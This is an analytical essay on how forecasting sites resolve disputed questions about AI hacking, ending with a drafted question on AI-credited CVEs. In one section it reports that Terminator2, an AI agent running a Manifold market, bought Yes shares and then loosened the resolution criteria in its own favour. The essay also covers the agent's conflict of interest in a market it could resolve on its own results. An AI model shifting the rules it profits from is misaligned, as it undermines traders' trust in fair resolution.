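Manifold's moderators have more power when a market's creator has disappeared. If the answer is obvious, they can resolve the market once the creator has gone two weeks without betting, commenting or creating anything. They give an active creator a day to respond. If the criteria are hard to interpret, they first try to reach the creator, for months if necessary. If they can't, three moderators must all agree on an answer, or they annul the market. This could matter for Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question on AI break-ins, because the copy's creator may well have left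 the site by 2033.

Neither Polymarket nor Kalshi appears to have run a question on an AI hacking milestone, although Kalshi's markets on the release of Mythos come close. Kalshi decides its own disputes. Its terms for an AI contract let it start a review of the outcome "at its sole discretion", and DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* explains that a committee of the company's board can make a binding decision, with no independent appeal. A trader who lost money because the Mythos contract names OpenAI as its source would have to persuade Kalshi, which wrote the contract.

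Polymarket lets anyone propose an answer by putting up a bond, typically $750. Others have two hours to dispute it by posting the same amount. A second dispute sends the question to a debate of one or two days, then to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA. One or two days is a short time to establish, for example, whether Claude or Carlini found a flaw in FreeBSD. The Next Web (2026) reports that nine anonymous wallets control more than half of the voting power.

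### A creator who bets and then clarifies

Polymarket's clarifications can't change a question's fundamental intent. Market creators on Manifold have more freedom, and they can bet on the markets they clarify. Terminator2, the AI agent that created the market on AI-discovered CVEs, bought 15 mana's worth of Yes shares at 49% and then expanded what would count as evidence.

Terminator2 almost certainly held Yes shares when it issued the clarification of 14 February 2026, which made a Yes resolution easier. The comment announcing the purchase on Manifold is undated, but the clarification answered a question that a trader had asked in reply to that comment.

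The clarification also removed the main risk to its bet, that CVE issuers wouldn't credit an AI. Anyone who had bought No for that reason had little reason left to expect a No resolution.

In Terminator2's defence, it had disclosed the bet and was answering a direct question. It had also written in the purchase comment that it expected a researcher to publish a paper crediting an AI agent, so it already had the idea of accepting papers as evidence when it placed the bet.

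The stake was also tiny. Fifteen mana buys about 30 shares at 49%, for a profit of roughly 15 mana if the market resolves Yes. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* says that creators earn 5 mana for each of the first 50 other traders, which would come to about 80 mana for this market, so Terminator2 had more to gain from attracting traders than from resolving the market unfairly.

Three days earlier, Terminator2 had issued a clarification against its own interest in *Will an AI agent run a profitable (>10% ROI) prediction market portfolio*, where it had apparently already bought Yes too. When a trader suggested that a bot called Dagonet already qualified, Terminator2 asked for proof of the bot's profits and autonomy instead of resolving the market Yes. But that market has a worse conflict of interest, because Terminator2 runs its own portfolio and could resolve the market based on its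 own results.

Manifold deliberately lets people create a market, trade in it and then resolve it by their own judgement. James Grugett, one of its founders, recalls that nearly everyone thought this was crazy. He credits much of the site's success to letting users create any question without a moderator's approval. That argument is a serious one in the case of AI hacking, since a stricter site might never have carried the CVE market.

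Manifold expects creators to clarify vague criteria and not to exploit technicalities in their own markets. Terminator2 was therefore right to answer the trader, but it could have settled the point before buying. The creator of another Manifold market, on whether an AI agent will cause a company major damage, promises not to trade in it and bans AI-written clarifications from the description. That creator still resolves the market at their own discretion, but has no shares that could influence the decision.

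Metaculus would probably have rejected Terminator2's CVE clarification, which replaced an explicit requirement for credit in a CVE report with a looser one. Metaculus administrators prefer to clarify an open question when it is new, when its criteria conflict, or when they can add detail without substantially changing the meaning.

### Changing the criteria and compensating traders

A creator who changes a question's criteria can offer a remedy to people who have already traded. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI* is about the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for high school students. The question originally required the AI's makers to publish the AI before the contest, presumably so that it couldn't have trained on the problems. The creator later replaced that condition with a ban on using any training data from the contest. Anyone who had traded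 before the change could ask for compensation and reverse their trade.

The new rule makes a Yes easier, because an unpublished system can now qualify. Suppose a trader had paid 40 mana for No shares that were worth only 25 mana after the change. The trader could get the 40 mana back, and the creator would bear the loss of 15. Traders who held Yes could keep their shares and the gain. Because the creator has to cover the losses without receiving any of the gains, there is good reason not to change criteria casually.

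Traders have to see the offer, ask, and trust the creator to pay. The offer could also be expensive in this market, where 87 people had traded about 67,000 mana by April 2025. It would have cost Terminator2 very little in the CVE market, where the total was only 920 mana.

The olympiad market resolves Yes if a similar Metaculus question resolves to a date before the deadline, so the creator's new rule could conflict with what Metaculus decides. Metaculus' *Question checklist* advises against making one question depend on another. Manifold's copy of the break-in question has the same weakness.

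### Annulling a question

Annulment does the least harm when it comes early. In January 2025, the blog Astral Codex Ten's annual forecasting contest included Metaculus' *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* (2025), which asked whether people could do this through one of several major AI interfaces before 2026. About 1,300 forecasters took part and gave a 75% chance. Metaculus annulled the question on 30 January, 20 days after it opened and two days before it was due to score the forecasts.

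Metaculus annulled the question instead of calling it Ambiguous, so the wording was presumably at fault. "Order using an AI interface" leaves room for argument, because an AI might choose the coffee and fill in the address but leave a person to press the button that pays for it. Questions about hacking have the same problem when an AI finds a flaw and a person checks and reports it.

Metaculus may also annul a question that has no clear way to resolve No. For example, a question might ask whether an AI has ever secretly found a zero-day. A leak could prove that one had, but no evidence could prove that none had. If the only realistic results are Yes and annulment, everyone should forecast close to 100%, whatever they believe about AI.

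People who were right lose more the later a question is annulled. On Metaculus, they get no score for the question. On Manifold, anyone who sold shares at a profit has to return the profit, which can leave them with a negative balance. Manifold also tells creators not to count on an annulment, so Terminator2 would have to persuade a moderator or the staff to cancel the CVE market if it concluded that Google's FFmpeg credit had made the market pointless.

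### Settling at the market price

The cash version of Manifold's Cybench market resolved on 13 February 2025, more than ten months before the benchmark's deadline, because Manifold was closing its "sweepstakes" markets. In these markets, people traded for prizes they could exchange for dollars. Manifold left open only those due to close before 3 March. The play-money version of the Cybench market continued.

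Manifold's chief executive told investors in a letter that fewer people had used the cash markets than the company had hoped, and that the markets had made the site confusing. American regulators had also become more permissive, which left established exchanges such as Kalshi better placed to compete.

Manifold resolved each of the six options to a percentage, apparently its last price, and the percentages add up to 100. The "75% to 85%" option resolved to 20%, so a share in it paid 20 cents. Ten months later, AI Digest put the best score at 82%, so the same share would have paid a dollar if the market had stayed open.

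But nobody knew the score in February. The last price was a reasonable estimate of what each share was worth. A trader who had bought at 10 cents could also keep the gain, which annulment would have erased. When a market has to close early for reasons unrelated to its wording, settling at the last price is probably fairer than returning everyone's stake.

The method works badly if traders know about it in advance. In a market with seven traders, one could buy enough shares to push up the price and then be paid at that price. Kalshi's rules let it settle a market at the last traded price if it considers the outcome unresolvable, so its traders have a similar incentive.

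Such markets also distort records of accuracy. An option that trades at 20% and resolves to 20% looks like a perfect forecast, even though nobody has compared it with a Cybench score. Researchers who measure how well Manifold predicts AI progress should use the play-money market instead of the cash one.

### Partial credit

A resolver can also resolve a market to a percentage. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends this when an ambiguous outcome gives neither side a clear win, on the grounds that a judgement such as "75% YES" is fairer than cancelling the market. The 2025 SQLite flaw, which Google credited to a person "with assistance from" Big Sleep, would suit this approach. But Manifold generally advises resolving a Yes/No market fully YES or fully NO unless there is a good reason not to.

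Partial credit makes prices harder to interpret. If traders expect either a full Yes or a full No, a price of 60% means a 60% chance of Yes. But the price would also be 60% if they were certain that the resolver would resolve the question at 60%.

A grader who gives partial credit can reward a prediction without establishing that the predicted event happened. State of AI Report publishes predictions every year and grades them the next. In 2025 it predicted that a cyberattack using deepfakes or AI agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN. *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded this "Partial" because the UN Security Council had taken up AI risks on 23 September 2026, but the report hadn't established that an attack had triggered an emergency debate.

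A Yes/No question with the same wording would resolve No. The half credit is for a correct guess about diplomacy, which is reasonable for a report on the whole field. But none of the predicted hacking happened, so the grade is useless as evidence about AI cyberattacks.

Partial grades also make a large difference to the report's record. Of the 69 predictions graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% if partials count as misses and 57% if they count as half a hit. The ten predictions from 2025 included two hits and five partials, so the same change raises their success rate from 20% to 45%.

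The forecasters grade their own predictions, and they haven't always been consistent. They gave a "Partial" to a prediction that a generative AI media company would face an investigation over the 2024 American election, commenting "Not yet, but there's still time." Other predictions that hadn't come true yet got a "Miss". They publish both success rates and a short reason for each grade, so readers can grade the predictions themselves.

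One of the report's open predictions is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the "complete weights" (the learned numbers that make up a model) of a leading lab's closed model. If attackers stole only half of the weights, a strict grader would have to mark the prediction as a miss, but under the report's past practice it would probably count as a partial.

### What a wrong resolution costs

The Brier score is a common way to measure the accuracy of a forecast:

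Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for Yes and 0 for No, and a lower score is better. A forecaster who gives 95% scores 0.05², or 0.0025, if the question resolves Yes and 0.95², or 0.9025, if it resolves No. The table also shows the other remedies and the payout for a trader who had bought 100 Yes shares for 49 mana.

| Resolution | 100 Yes shares pay | Brier score of a 95% forecast |
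|---|---|---|
| Yes | 100 mana | 0.0025 |
| No | Nothing | 0.9025 |
| 50% | 50 mana | 0.2025 |
| Annulled | The 49 mana they cost | None |

If a forecaster gives an event a 95% chance and it happens, but the resolver wrongly answers No, the mistake adds as much to the forecaster's total Brier score as 361 correct resolutions would. Metaculus' combined forecasts averaged a Brier score of 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021. For a forecaster with that average over 100 questions, one such mistake would raise it to 0.117.

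The penalty for wrongly resolving a question as No is 2f − 1, where f is the forecast probability of Yes. It is 0.9 for a forecast of 95% and zero for a forecast of 50%, so wrong resolutions do the most harm to forecasters who were confident and right.

Even a small error rate matters. Suppose an event really has a 95% chance of happening, but resolvers get the answer wrong one time in 20. The chance that the question resolves Yes is then

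(0.95 × 0.95) + (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.905

A forecaster who keeps to 95% can expect an average score of 0.088, compared with 0.048 if resolvers made no mistakes. They would score slightly better by entering 90.5%, but people who read that number as the chance of the event would underestimate how likely it is.

### The letter and the intent

Many of these disputes are about whether a resolver should follow the words of the criteria or what the writer meant. The best argument for following the words is that they are the only thing every forecaster can see. Someone who checked the CVE records and bought No because nobody had credited an AI was following the criteria exactly. Only the creator can be sure what was meant, and on Manifold the creator may own shares.

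The best argument for resolving questions by their intent is that people read forecasts to learn about the world, and question writers can't foresee everything that might happen. OpenAI's system card for deep research gave a post-mitigation rating of Medium, while the survey had asked for a pre-mitigation rating. Resolving the question No on those grounds would have followed the text but misled readers.

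A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* agrees that the average Manifold market is much too vague, but says that Metaculus questions often have a fairly clear answer and then resolve differently on what most people would call a technicality. The commenter also thinks that many people wouldn't bother to ask questions if every site demanded Metaculus' precision.

Metaculus sometimes interprets a question by its intent rather than its literal wording. One question is whether a nuclear detonation will occur in a Japanese city by 2030. Metaculus says common sense makes this about the *next* detonation, even though the literal wording has been satisfied since 1945. It treated its question about Facebook's news feed as one about the *first* occurrence. The CVE market has no start date and could be read either way.

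Neither reading a question literally nor reading it for intent consistently favours one side. Under the CVE market's original wording, a literal reader would accept the FFmpeg flaw and reject the uncredited Linux flaws. Someone reading for intent might do the opposite, since Claude Code found serious flaws in software that much of the world relies on.

It makes sense to follow the words where they are clear and to use the intent behind them only to choose between plausible readings. Creators who hold shares in the market should be especially reluctant to depart from the text. But terms such as "CVE report" often seem clear until someone has to apply them to a real case.

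Unless a question's author specifies otherwise, Metaculus assumes that the question is about the true answer, not what a particular source publishes. For Cybench, this default would favour the corrected score for Claude Opus 4.5 over the one Anthropic first published. It wouldn't settle the question about AI break-ins, where the report is part of the event because the wording is that an AI will "be reported" to have gained access.

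Some disagreements over wording need an outsider to settle them. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a bet made in 2016 on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for less than $100 by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what "regularly", "sells" and even "restaurant" meant, so the dispute went to an arbiter, who also had to make the terms more precise. That bet had only two parties, but hundreds of people may have forecast on a hacking question by the time its wording is disputed, each with their own idea of what "independently" meant.

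## How to draft a question on AI hacking, with a worked example

A writer can settle many disputes over wording before a question opens, when nobody has a stake in the answer. The draft below rewrites Terminator2's market on AI-discovered CVEs as a question for calendar year 2027. It requires 1,000 flaws instead of one, because a single discovery by an AI was no longer much of a milestone by late 2026.

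### Where to set the threshold

In November 2026, Otto, a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience, described using two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 sites use (*I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, 2026). The work took six hours. The same month, OpenAI launched a model for security work and reported that its AI had helped find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws*, 2026).

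A question with a higher threshold needs to define what it counts. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) gives three figures for Anthropic's discoveries: 23,019 findings, 1,611 entries in a public ledger, and 126 published CVE records. A question that asked for "1,000 vulnerabilities found by Claude" would already have resolved Yes on the first two figures but not the third. The draft counts published CVE records because outsiders can check them.

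VulnCheck had credited 442 records to Anthropic by 9 November. A threshold of 1,000 is more than twice that, and the draft counts only severe flaws in widely used software, while the 442 had no such limits. The threshold should still be reachable. According to Epoch AI, the 21 organisations whose software the draft covers published about 1,550 high- and critical-severity records in June 2026. At that rate, an AI developer would need credit for about one in 19 of those records over the year.

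The draft covers one developer at a time because a total across developers is harder to establish. VulnCheck counted 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery by mid-2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, that figure combines a VulnCheck researcher's log of Anthropic's disclosures with data from a Berkeley research group. A resolver would have to merge such lists again in 2028 and remove duplicates.

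Other developers may have found more than Anthropic without VulnCheck knowing. Just before opening the question, the writer should apply the finished rules to 2026 and raise the threshold if anyone has already passed it.

### The draft

The draft uses CVSS, the standard scale from 0 to 10, to measure severity. Scores of 7.0 and above are high or critical.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Title | Will one developer's AI be publicly credited with finding 1,000 serious flaws in other organisations' software in 2027? |
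| Event | This resolves Yes if at least 1,000 CVE records meet all the conditions below for AI models from a single developer. Rejected records don't count. |
| AI | A machine-learning model must have identified the flaw before any person did, by working out what was wrong with the program. A crash that a fuzzer produced doesn't count, even if a model set up the fuzzer. |
| Human help | People may choose the software or the file, give general instructions, confirm the flaw and report it. They may not describe the flaw to the model or direct it to anything smaller than a file. |
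| Software | One of the 21 organisations named in the fine print must have issued the record for its own product. The AI developer's own products don't count. |
| Severity | The record must give a CVSS score of at least 7.0. Version 4.0 takes priority, then 3.1, then 3.0. |
| Novelty | Nobody may have described the flaw publicly before the report, and the software's maker must not name an earlier finder. |
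| Dates | The maker must have received the report in 2027 (UTC), and the record must be public by 31 May 2028. If no report date is available, the record's publication date must fall between 16 May and 31 December 2027. |
| Sources | The CVE record settles the issuer, score and publication date. For the finder and the report date, use the maker's notice or CVE credit, then a written account by whoever ran the AI, then VulnCheck's list. A credit to a person "using" the model is enough. |
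| Missing evidence | Anyone may submit a list of records, with a source for each credit, by 31 May 2028. A sourced entry counts unless someone shows by 14 June that it fails a condition. If no list has 1,000 valid entries, this resolves No. |
| Resolver | A named person decides, with a named substitute. Neither may forecast on the question or work for an AI developer. |

### Why the draft is worded this way

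The original market excluded "AI coding assistants", which made it unclear whether anything Claude Code found would count. The draft avoids product categories and requires an AI to be the first to work out what was wrong. People can do everything before and after that step.

Some searches for flaws use several models. Willison quotes a timeline in which the security firm Wiz discovers a PHP flaw using its own tool along with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. PHP isn't on the draft's list, but the same thing could happen with Windows. The fine print should say that a flaw found using several models counts only for the developer whose model the source names as the finder. If Wiz didn't say which model spotted the flaw, it would count for neither Google nor OpenAI.

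The 21 organisations are the ones in Epoch AI's count of severe flaws. The writer should copy their names into the fine print in case Epoch AI changes the list. The words "for its own product" are needed because Google issued the record for the FFmpeg flaw, and a rule based only on the issuer would count flaws in software from outside the list.

Excluding the developer's own products removes many real discoveries. Microsoft's July 2026 update fixed a record 622 flaws, and The Next Web reports that the company credited AI for the surge. But outsiders can't easily check how a company found a flaw in its own code. The CVE Program's pilot also bars AI companies from assigning CVE numbers to flaws in these 21 organisations' products, so a developer can't reach 1,000 by issuing the records itself.

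The draft takes its order of CVSS versions from Epoch AI, which needed a rule for records with more than one score. It uses scores from the CVE record rather than the US National Vulnerability Database. According to Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm*, the database announced in April 2026 that it would no longer analyse every flaw.

The original market did not need to exclude deliberately vulnerable apps, because the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) already forbid issuers to assign CVE IDs to flaws planted for education or research. The rules also let issuers reject a record after publishing it, for example because it duplicates another, so the resolver needs to check each record's status on the cut-off date.

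The cut-off allows for late disclosure. According to Sonatype, Anthropic's policy gives a software maker 90 days from the report before disclosure, with a possible extension of 45 days. A flaw reported on 31 December 2027 should therefore be public by 14 May 2028. CVE issuers then have up to 72 hours to publish the record, which leaves two weeks to complete the lists.

The rule for records without a report date is also based on the 135 days. A flaw reported on the last day of 2026 should be public by 15 May 2027, so a record that appears after that probably describes a flaw reported in 2027. The rule will let in some older flaws because disclosure can run late. More than 150 of Anthropic's findings had already passed the company's disclosure deadline when The Next Web wrote about them.

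CVE credits can't be the only evidence, because Syed found none in records from Microsoft, GitHub or Linux. But Red Hat included credits in 82 of 143 records, and Apache in 60 of 96. Syed also published a tool that checks whether a record has a credit, which would save the resolver some time. When sources disagree, the draft gives priority to the software's maker, which usually has less to gain from exaggerating what the AI did.

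Even with written accounts, credit may be scarce. According to Sonatype's ledger, the 271 Firefox bugs that Mythos Preview found led to about 40 CVE numbers, only three of which individually credited Anthropic. The draft accepts one written account for a whole batch of flaws if it lists their CVE numbers.

Nobody will read 1,000 accounts closely, because at a minute each that would take almost 17 hours, far beyond Metaculus' 15-minute limit. Under the draft, sourced entries therefore count unless somebody objects, and forecasters who expect a No have a reason to look for bad ones. On Metaculus, administrators would resolve the question instead of the named resolver.

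### Six test cases

The verdicts below assume that each flaw meets the draft's other conditions.

| Case | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| A model finds the flaw and a person confirms it | Yes |
| A person chooses the file that the model searches | Yes |
| A model guides a fuzzer, and the fuzzer's crash reveals the flaw | No |
| A model rediscovers a flaw described in its training data | No |
| The developer publishes only a hash of its report | No, unless the report and CVE record follow in time |
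| The maker learns of the flaw in December and the issuer numbers it in January | Yes for December 2027, No for December 2026 |

**Human confirmation.** NOVA, a system from the security company Palo Alto Networks, reads a project's code, proposes flaws, and writes and tests a demonstration of each. Unit 42, the company's research team, says NOVA needs no human until the final review. If the draft question counted that review as disqualifying human help, it would exclude one of the most automated systems in use. According to notes from the CVE Program (2026), the researcher Ben Edwards pointed out at a July forum that AI findings still have to pass human review before they become CVE records.

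**Choosing the file.** The question allows a person to choose which file the model searches, but not to name the faulty function. Carlini's script for searching Linux passes because it gave Claude Code one file at a time. The rule is somewhat arbitrary, since one file can have ten lines and another ten thousand, but a resolver can usually apply it from a short description of the method.

The verdict on the **guided fuzzer** is the one people could most reasonably dispute. A model may show real skill in deciding which code a fuzzer should test, but that skill doesn't count under the draft. Accounts of such work rarely separate the model's contribution from luck, and the phrase "novel reasoning" in the original market left traders unsure what would count. A model still qualifies if it works out the flaw from the code and then runs a fuzzer to confirm it.

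To deal with rediscovered flaws, the draft asks whether anyone had already described the flaw publicly. A resolver can search for that, whereas outsiders don't know what is in a model's training data. An OpenAI project shows why this check matters. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) reports that the system "reproduced" 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built 948 working exploits, for $1.2 million. Markovic (2026), in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, adds that the system wrote a patch for each flaw.

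"Reproduced" suggests that the flaws were already known. Yet the headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, uses the word "found", and according to the article's summary, a third of the flaws were under public discussion. That third would fail the novelty condition, and a resolver would need a list showing which of the rest were new. The run is impressive evidence that AI can write exploits, but the draft question is about finding flaws.

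A **hash** is a short code that a program calculates from a document. Anyone can recalculate it later to confirm that the document hasn't changed, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the text. Anthropic published 14 hashes, each 56 characters long, with Mythos Preview to show that it had certain reports without revealing the flaws they describe. A hash proves that a document existed on a certain date, but not that the flaw it describes is real. Sonatype's ledger therefore lists such claims as "alleged" and reserves "confirmed" for discoveries that an official notice, a CVE record or an authoritative post attributes to AI.

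Once the developer reveals the report, the hash is useful evidence of dates, though it can also count against the developer. If the hash dates from 2026 and the report shows that the maker already knew about the flaw, the flaw is too old to qualify.

The draft uses the date of the report because the year in a CVE number is unreliable. When OpenSSL announced AISLE's 12 flaws in January 2026, ten had numbers from 2025 and two had numbers from 2026, according to *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*. The CVE rules let an issuer choose the year in which it reserved the number, published the record or saw the first public disclosure.

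### Testing the draft on two people

The writer of a question has trouble noticing ambiguity in it because they know what every phrase is supposed to mean. Two people who haven't discussed the draft can test it better by separately deciding whether each of 20 cases counts. The cases can include real discoveries, such as the Firefox flaws, and invented ones meant to be hard to classify.

Suppose that they agree on 18 cases and that each says Yes to 10. They must both have said Yes to nine and No to nine, and split on two. Their raw agreement is 18/20, or 0.90. But two people who tossed coins would also agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

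κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Each person said Yes half the time, so the agreement expected by chance is (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5), or 0.50. That gives (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80, which means their agreement beyond chance was 80% of the maximum possible.

The correction matters most when the cases are too easy. If each person says Yes to only one case, and they choose different ones, they still agree on 18 of 20, all of them obvious failures. But the agreement expected by chance is now 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05. The writer should therefore choose a set of cases in which about half seem likely to count.

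Twenty cases can expose a bad clause, but they are too few to measure the error rate precisely. With two disagreements in 20, the 95% exact interval for the true rate in similar cases is about 1% to 32%. The disagreements themselves are more useful than the score, because they can show which condition to fix. If both involve fuzzers, the writer should rewrite the condition that covers them and try it on new cases, preferably with new people, since the first pair may have learned what the writer wants.

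Two readers can also agree on a meaning that the title doesn't suggest. To catch this, a third person could judge the same cases after seeing only the title. Any case they answer differently is a resolution risk, even if the criteria are clear.

AI models can do the first round cheaply, but copies of one model aren't independent readers. When Bosse and colleagues had three copies of a Gemini-based agent resolve 1,499 questions, the two with the same prompt disagreed on 70, and each disagreed with the third, which had a different prompt, on 100 to 102. A writer should at least vary the prompt, and preferably the model.

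### How often questions turn out to be flawed

Bosse and colleagues also measured how often written questions fail. Their AI agents drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts, and other agents rejected about nine in ten because they seemed ambiguous, trivial or hard to resolve. An expert forecaster then carefully resolved a random 100 of the remaining questions and concluded that three needed annulling.

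All three questions failed because of their sources. Two relied on sources that didn't publish the necessary data, and the third relied on data that the US government stopped collecting during a shutdown. A question that relied on the National Vulnerability Database for credits would fail like the first two. Before relying on a source, question writers should check that it has the data they need for a past case.

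From those three failures, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions need annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. The 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the difference could be due to chance. The two sets of questions also cover different subjects and periods, so this is weak evidence that AI agents write better questions than people.

Expert forecasters rated 8.1% of 149 questions as ambiguous or otherwise too flawed to resolve, and a further 16.8% as resolvable but trivial or uninteresting. The 8.1% is about twice the estimated annulment rate, likely in part because an ambiguous question can still resolve easily if events turn out to be clear-cut. For example, a vague definition of "autonomous" doesn't affect the resolution if no AI finds anything that year.

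The agents that resolved the questions also made mistakes, giving two wrong answers and missing two annulments in the sample of 100. They had particular trouble confirming that something hadn't happened. If a search finds no news of an American attack on Greenland, that is good evidence that there wasn't one. Finding no news of additions to a sanctions list proves little, because someone has to check the list itself. Credits for AI discoveries are more like sanctions list entries, so the draft requires people who want a Yes to submit the records.

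Error rates may be higher than these for questions about hacking. Most of the 1,499 questions were about policy, markets, diplomacy, court cases and similar news, and AI was not a main topic. Resolving a hacking question can require deciding what a word like "independently" means, which isn't necessary for a question about Spanish bond yields. Even the questions in this set took an average of 13 minutes each to resolve carefully, and the slowest took 55.

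### Precise wording and willing readers

The draft has more than 300 words of criteria, and many forecasters won't read them all. Dardaman and Gupta (2023) argue in *Asking Better Questions* that forecasting depends on both the quality and the volume of participation. A slightly vague question may be more useful than a perfectly worded one if it attracts far more forecasters.

Long criteria don't necessarily drive forecasters away. The RAND question on state cyberattacks had some of the most detailed rules of any question on AI hacking and attracted 67 forecasters, while Manifold's short CVE market had 17 traders. This suggests that other things matter more than the level of detail, but it doesn't show that detail attracts forecasters, because the platforms recruit people differently.

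Each condition added for precision also raises the chance that a genuine success won't resolve the question Yes. Suppose an AI finds 1,000 serious flaws, and the evidence for each of six conditions has a 95% chance of being good enough. If those chances are independent, the question has only a 74% chance (0.95⁶) of resolving Yes. The draft reduces this risk by accepting sourced entries unless someone objects, though this lets in a few that shouldn't count.

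The best compromise is probably to put the conditions that most affect the forecast in the title and first paragraph: the number, the severity, whose software it is, and the dates. The order of CVSS versions can go in the fine print. The writer can also use the 20 test cases to decide what to cut. A condition should go if removing it wouldn't change the verdict on any of them and the writer can't think of a realistic case where it would.

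A numeric question, such as "How many records will meet these conditions?", needs no threshold, so the writer doesn't have to guess in advance which number will be interesting. The answer is informative whether it is 50 or 5,000. But every disputed record would affect the answer, whereas on a Yes/No question with a threshold of 1,000, disputes would matter only if the total were close to 1,000.

### Several narrow questions

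A low forecast on the draft could mean that people doubt AI's ability or that they expect its developers to publish little. Anthropic's ledger gives them reason to expect silence, because The Next Web reports that it never grew beyond its original 1,611 entries. Separate questions could distinguish the two:

- How many high- and critical-severity records will the 21 organisations publish in 2027?
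- Will any AI developer publish a list of CVE records for flaws that its models found in 2027?
- If one does, will at least 1,000 records on a single developer's list meet the draft's conditions?
- How many of the listed flaws will attackers have exploited by 31 May 2028?

The third question would be annulled if no list appeared. Suppose forecasters think there is a 40% chance that a list will appear and, if it does, a 70% chance that it will have 1,000 valid records. If we ignore lists that other people might compile, the probability for the draft question should be 0.40 × 0.70, or 28%. It is that low mostly because forecasters doubt that a list will be disclosed.

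The last question covers whether attackers exploit the flaws, which the draft leaves out. VulnCheck could confirm that attackers had exploited only 14 of the 1,061 AI-attributed flaws, or 1.3%, which is about the rate for all flaws. A policymaker worried about attacks may care more about that number than about whether AI has found a thousand flaws.

There is some evidence that narrow questions improve forecasts on broad ones. Bosse and colleagues took 500 of their questions and had an AI agent write three to five smaller questions about each. When the forecasting model was given research and forecasts on these, its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. It improved in 94.4% of the random resamples they used to check the result. However, the agents researched the smaller questions two days after the main ones, so newer information may explain part of the gain. The experiment also kept the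 broad questions, so it supports adding narrow questions more than replacing broad ones with them.

Dardaman and Gupta mention a more ambitious version, in which Tetlock's team arranges uncertainties about AI into trees of conditional questions. It is hard to find enough people to answer them. If the CVE market's 17 traders had split evenly across four questions, each question would have had about four traders. A writer who expects so few traders should probably open only two questions, the draft itself and the one on whether any developer will publish a list.
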